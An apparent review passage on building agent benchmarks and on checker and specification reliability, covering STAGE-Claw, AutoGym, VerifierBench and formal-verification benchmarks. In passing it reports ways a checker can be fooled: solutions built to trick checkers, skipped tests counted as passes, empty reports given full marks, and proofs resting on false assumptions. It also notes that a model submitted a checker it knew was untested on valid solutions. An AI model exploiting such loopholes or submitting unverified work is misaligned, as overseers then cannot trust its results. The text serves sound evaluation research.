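*STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts from short hints about possible tasks for a personal assistant, such as planning meals from the contents of a fridge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turns each hint into a task description, instructions for setting up the environment, a target state and a program that checks it. The tasks use a real computer with its own calendar, email, reminders and notes. A second agent builds the environment twice to confirm that the results match, checks the other parts and sends faulty tasks back for repair, which took an average of 2.67 rounds. Three people then reviewed the 46 candidates and rejected 6.

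Using real apps exposes errors that a text-based check would miss. In one attempt, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote a good briefing but saved the appointments in a file instead of adding them to the calendar. When Liang and colleagues let agents describe such changes in text instead of making them, Qwen's average score rose from 59.7 to 64.6 out of 100, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 59.8 to 66.7.

*AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) begins with a plan of the solution, the data it needs and the criteria for success. In one example, the task is to determine whether a company's Asia-Pacific metal suppliers are "hitting the mark" this quarter. The plan is to calculate their rate of on-time deliveries and compare it with a target from a policy table. A model then generates the tables, including decoys such as a target for a different measure. The system runs the planned calculation on these tables to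 get the expected results: 78 of 96 deliveries were on time, or 81.25%, below the target of 90%. Like AutoCodeBench, *AutoGym* constructs tasks solution-first, but it also creates the environment after the solution.

| | TASTE | STAGE-Claw | AutoGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A sequence of tools | A short hint from a person | A plan of the solution |
| Environment | Existing, with added records | Generated, on real apps | Generated tables |
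| Expected result | Running the reference calls | A model writes it | Running the planned solution |
| Checker | The existing final-state check | A new program for each task | Rules, with model judges for open-ended parts |
| Human review | The 15 unsolved tasks | All candidates | All tasks kept |
| Cost per task | About $2.60 | $35–40 | $2–8, without human review |

AutoGym also gives evidence of how much of a generated set's difficulty comes from faults. Noronha and colleagues generated 350 office tasks with difficult settings and called a task hard if Claude Opus 4.6 averaged less than 0.30 over eight attempts. The share of hard tasks fell from 57% to 39% after three rounds of repair and the removal of 70 tasks. The number of easy tasks rose from 105 to about 143 even though the set had shrunk, so repair must have made at least 38 tasks easy.

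## VerifierBench: whether models can write reliable checkers

In STAGE-Claw, a model writes a new checker for every task, and three people review the results. Without such a review, a generated benchmark is only as reliable as the model's checkers. A checker is harder to write than a solution. An agent booking a table for four needs only one sequence of calls that works, but a checker has to accept every sequence that leads to the right booking and reject a booking for five. The checker's writer must work out which details the task requires and which can vary.

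*VerifierBench*, from October 2026, measures this skill on 222 tasks from six existing benchmarks. A model gets the same instruction and environment as an agent that has to solve the task, but not the reference answer or the original checker. It writes a program that returns pass or fail for any proposed solution. The researchers then run this program on hidden solutions, about 22 per task:

| Kind of solution | Right verdict | Number |
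|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | pass | 222 |
| Other valid solutions | pass | 1,344 |
| Ordinary errors, such as a missing step or a wrong value | fail | 2,629 |
| Attempts to trick the checker | fail | 798 |

Of the 1,344 other valid solutions, 840 differ from the reference answer only in formatting or similar details. The other 504 use a different implementation or series of steps.

### Six checks on the existing checkers

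These verdicts are useful only if they are right, and the original benchmarks' checkers can have faults too. The researchers therefore put every task through six checks:

1. **Replay.** They ran the original checker on every solution and compared its verdict with the one they had assigned when they built the solution. They settled disagreements by going back to the task's requirements.
2. **Repeatability.** They ran the checker again from the same starting state, to see whether its verdict changed.
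3. **Provenance.** They linked each recorded verdict to the exact version of the solution and checker that produced it.
4. **Consistency.** They looked for pairs of solutions that give a checker identical information but need opposite verdicts, which no checker could get right.
5. **Trivial checkers.** They confirmed that each task's solutions would expose a checker that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference answer.
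6. **Mutation testing.** They altered one condition at a time in the original checker, 1,410 times in all, and confirmed that at least one solution then got a different verdict.

VerifierBench started with 267 tasks, and 45 were removed because of confirmed defects. Of these, 37 came from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that runs its tests with a tool called pytest. Pytest skips a test when, for example, the test needs a program that isn't installed. Terminal-Bench's software for reading pytest's reports counted skipped tests as passes, so a solution could pass without being checked against every requirement. This fault led to the removal of 35 tasks. The other two had different faults, so no Terminal-Bench tasks remained.

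Outside Terminal-Bench, the researchers removed only 8 of 230 tasks. Five came from the Berkeley leaderboard, where the reference answers conflicted with the rules on default arguments. In the other three, from SWE-bench Verified, the software misread the test output and gave full marks to an empty report, so a change that did nothing could pass.

Some of the remaining checkers may still give wrong reference verdicts, even though these checks removed a low share of tasks outside Terminal-Bench. They removed only 3 of the 50 tasks taken from SWE-bench Verified (6%), while OpenAI found faults in at least 16% of that benchmark.

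### How models scored

About 69% of the hidden solutions are invalid, so a program that rejects everything would be right 69% of the time. *VerifierBench* avoids rewarding this by using *normalized balanced accuracy*. It averages two percentages over all the tasks and combines them:

score = valid solutions accepted + invalid solutions rejected − 100

A checker that always rejects accepts 0% of valid solutions and rejects 100% of invalid ones, so it scores 0 + 100 − 100 = 0. A checker that always accepts also scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. The score equals a − b in the formula for checker errors. If a checker scored 62 and its error rates were the same for two models, a true gap of 10 points between them would appear as about 6.

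The researchers tested 19 models with the same agent software. The models accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid ones. Here are six of them:

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
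| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 44.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

The agent software makes a large difference to scores. Claude Opus 4.8 rose to 66.2 in Claude Code, the highest in the study, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 52.9 to 26.2 in Codex. Each model wrote only one checker per task in each setup, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

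Averaged over the 19 models, the results also depend heavily on what the checker has to examine:

| What the checker examines | Tasks | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 95 | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| An agent's actions and their effects | 80 | 27.7% | 85.2% |
| Changes to a program | 47 | 40.2% | 90.6% |

A checker for tool calls can mostly compare function names and arguments, but one for longer tasks may have to replay an agent's actions and judge the result. On these longer tasks, every model's checkers accepted fewer than half of the valid solutions.

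### A permitted lookup that causes rejection

In one task from the banking part of τ²-bench, the agent has to submit a credit-card application and record why the customer is closing an account. It may also look up the customer's past disputes, which doesn't change the database.

GPT-6 Astra, running in Claude Code, wrote a checker to catch unwanted changes. The checker rejects any solution that uses a tool outside its list of permitted tools. The model left the dispute lookup off the list, although the task allows it. All nine valid solutions in the hidden set include this lookup, so the checker rejected all nine for an "unrelated or unsupported mutation", without running any of them. A plain comparison of the final database would have ignored the lookup.

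The model tested its checker on a solution it had written itself, but that solution also left out the lookup. The test failed because the model had already used the 20 runs it was allowed in the task's environment. The model acknowledged that it had never seen the checker accept a valid solution, but submitted the checker anyway.

More reasoning didn't fix such problems. Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort increased its score by 0.5 points in one setup and lowered it by 1.3 in another. At high effort, it tended to use up its runs before it had finished testing. In the common setup, this happened on 77 of the 127 tasks that allowed such runs, compared with 4 at low effort.

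A trial solution can pass without exposing an unnecessary rule in the checker. For a repair to Django, the web framework, GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker that rejects any change to a file named `__init__.py`. Ordinary Django code also uses that file name, and all four valid solutions in the hidden set edit such a file. The model's own trial solution edited a different file, so the checker accepted it, and further trials on that file would have passed too. Finding the mistake would have required considering where else a programmer might reasonably make the repair.

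### What these errors would do to a benchmark

GPT-6 Astra's checkers accept 67.4% of valid solutions and 5.4% of invalid ones. If a benchmark used checkers with these acceptance rates, an agent that solves 60% of the tasks would get a reported score of about 43% (0.6 × 0.674 + 0.4 × 0.054).

Most of the errors come from a minority of checkers that reject every solution in their task's hidden set. These checkers caused 88% to 96% of the false rejections in the records of nine models. Builders can detect them by running each checker on one solution they know to be valid.

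A separate run of GPT-6 Astra shows how much this would help. Its 222 checkers accepted 64.0% of valid solutions and 5.0% of invalid ones, but 75 of them rejected everything. The other 147 accept about 97% of valid solutions and about 7.5% of invalid ones. The second rate is higher without the 75 because they rejected every invalid solution. With the remaining checkers, an agent that solves 60% of the tasks would score about 61%.

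Discarding those checkers would also remove a third of the tasks, probably more from some task types than others. In the main results, GPT-6 Astra's checkers accepted 92.8% of valid solutions for tool calls but only 31.0% for tasks that involve an agent's actions and their effects. The benchmark would therefore lose many of its longer tasks unless the builders repaired the checkers. The 97% may also be too high, because many of the valid solutions are close copies of the reference answer. For example, the four valid solutions for the Django task are the same repair with superficial variations.

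Unlike the models in this experiment, benchmark builders usually have a reference solution they can run a checker on, as in FACET and in solution-first construction. To catch a checker that accepts only that solution, they also need to run it on other valid solutions, such as ones that leave out a default argument or make an extra lookup.

### Checking by proof

A proof can cover every permitted input, while even hundreds of generated tests leave some untried. In formal verification, a *specification* states in precise logic what a program must do, and software checks a proof that the program does it. For the exercise about counting ages, the specification could require the result to equal the number of entries greater than 60. A program that used `>=` instead of `>` could not pass verification, even if nobody thought to test a list containing 60.

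The model has to supply the proof, or enough hints for the software to find it, so a correct program fails if the model can't prove it correct.

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,504 specifications in three languages for verified programming. At least one of nine models wrote a program with an accepted proof for 82% of the tasks tested in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny finds many steps of a proof automatically, while Lean usually needs more of them written out. But the tasks also differed between languages, so the percentages don't show how much harder one language is than another.

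Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *AlgoVeri* by writing equivalent specifications in all three languages for 77 textbook algorithms. In results from February 2026, Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% of them in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean.

Models have since become much better at this. *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that a system using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose weights are public, had proved all 77 in Lean for about 9 cents each. The system could make far more attempts than Gemini, which had 15 rounds to repair its answer. Whole projects are still harder. *Vero* (2026) asks agents to write and prove programs with many parts, and the best system fully solved 27 of 43.

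The two results on the 77 algorithms also differ in what counts as success. Zhao and colleagues had a language model check whether each proved program used the requested algorithm. In Dafny, 55.8% of Gemini's programs passed the proof check, but only 40.3% passed both checks. Some of those that passed only the proof check included a false assumption, which makes it possible to prove anything. Others used a simpler, slower algorithm that gives the same results, which the specification allowed. Ganguly and colleagues block such false assumptions but don't check which algorithm a program uses, so Gemini's comparable score in Lean is 9.1%.

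### When the specification is wrong

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its specification requires only that the result is not negative. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program correctly returns 462. A program that always returns 0 also meets the specification, and Dafny accepts it.

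Their tool looks for such gaps by making small changes to a correct program. If a changed version still passes the proof check but gives a different result on some input, the specification allows more than one answer. The tool can also prove that a specification allows only one answer, by showing that any two results that meet it for the same input must be equal. Of 3,910 specifications from two existing benchmarks, 3,323 (85%) allowed more than one answer. These are not all mistakes, because some tasks have several correct answers. But in one of the benchmarks, 70% of the single-function specifications labelled as strong allowed more than one.

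A specification can also require the wrong thing. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a set of hand-written Lean specifications for 161 problems adapted from HumanEval. They found arguable errors in 80 of them, and CLEVER's builders accepted every finding. That rate is much higher than in HumanEval itself, where Liu and colleagues found that 11% of the reference answers were faulty. One likely reason is that a specification has to be right even for unusual inputs that no test would include.

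Tests can catch some of these errors. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an encryption routine that stored two bits of a message in each number, which is right for the smallest version of the encryption method but wrong for the larger ones. The routine passed all its proof checks, and only tests with known correct results for the larger versions exposed the fault.

The risk is greater when a model writes both the specification and the program. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced a method in which a model first writes its solution in Dafny. On HumanEval, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no condition on the result, so Dafny had confirmed only basic properties, such as that the program eventually stops. Their own method requires a real condition, yet 11.5% of its proved programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another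 failed hidden tests. Poor specifications are the most likely cause, though faulty tests could also explain some failures.

Models can write good specifications for small functions. In the audit of CLEVER, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote specifications that it judged valid for 159 of the 161 problems, and the researchers inspected its work for obvious errors. It could prove only 67 of them equivalent to the reference specifications, mostly because the reference was wrong or based on a different interpretation of the problem. Larger programs are much harder to specify. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which replaces the tests for real software issues with specifications, identifies writing the specification as the main obstacle. It cites a study in which the best model passed only 20.2% of tasks that required specifying parts of whole projects.

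A specification is a checker, so builders can test it in the same way, by turning it into a program and running it on results they know to be right or wrong. For the ladder, a single wrong result, 0, is enough to expose the problem, because the specification accepts it.
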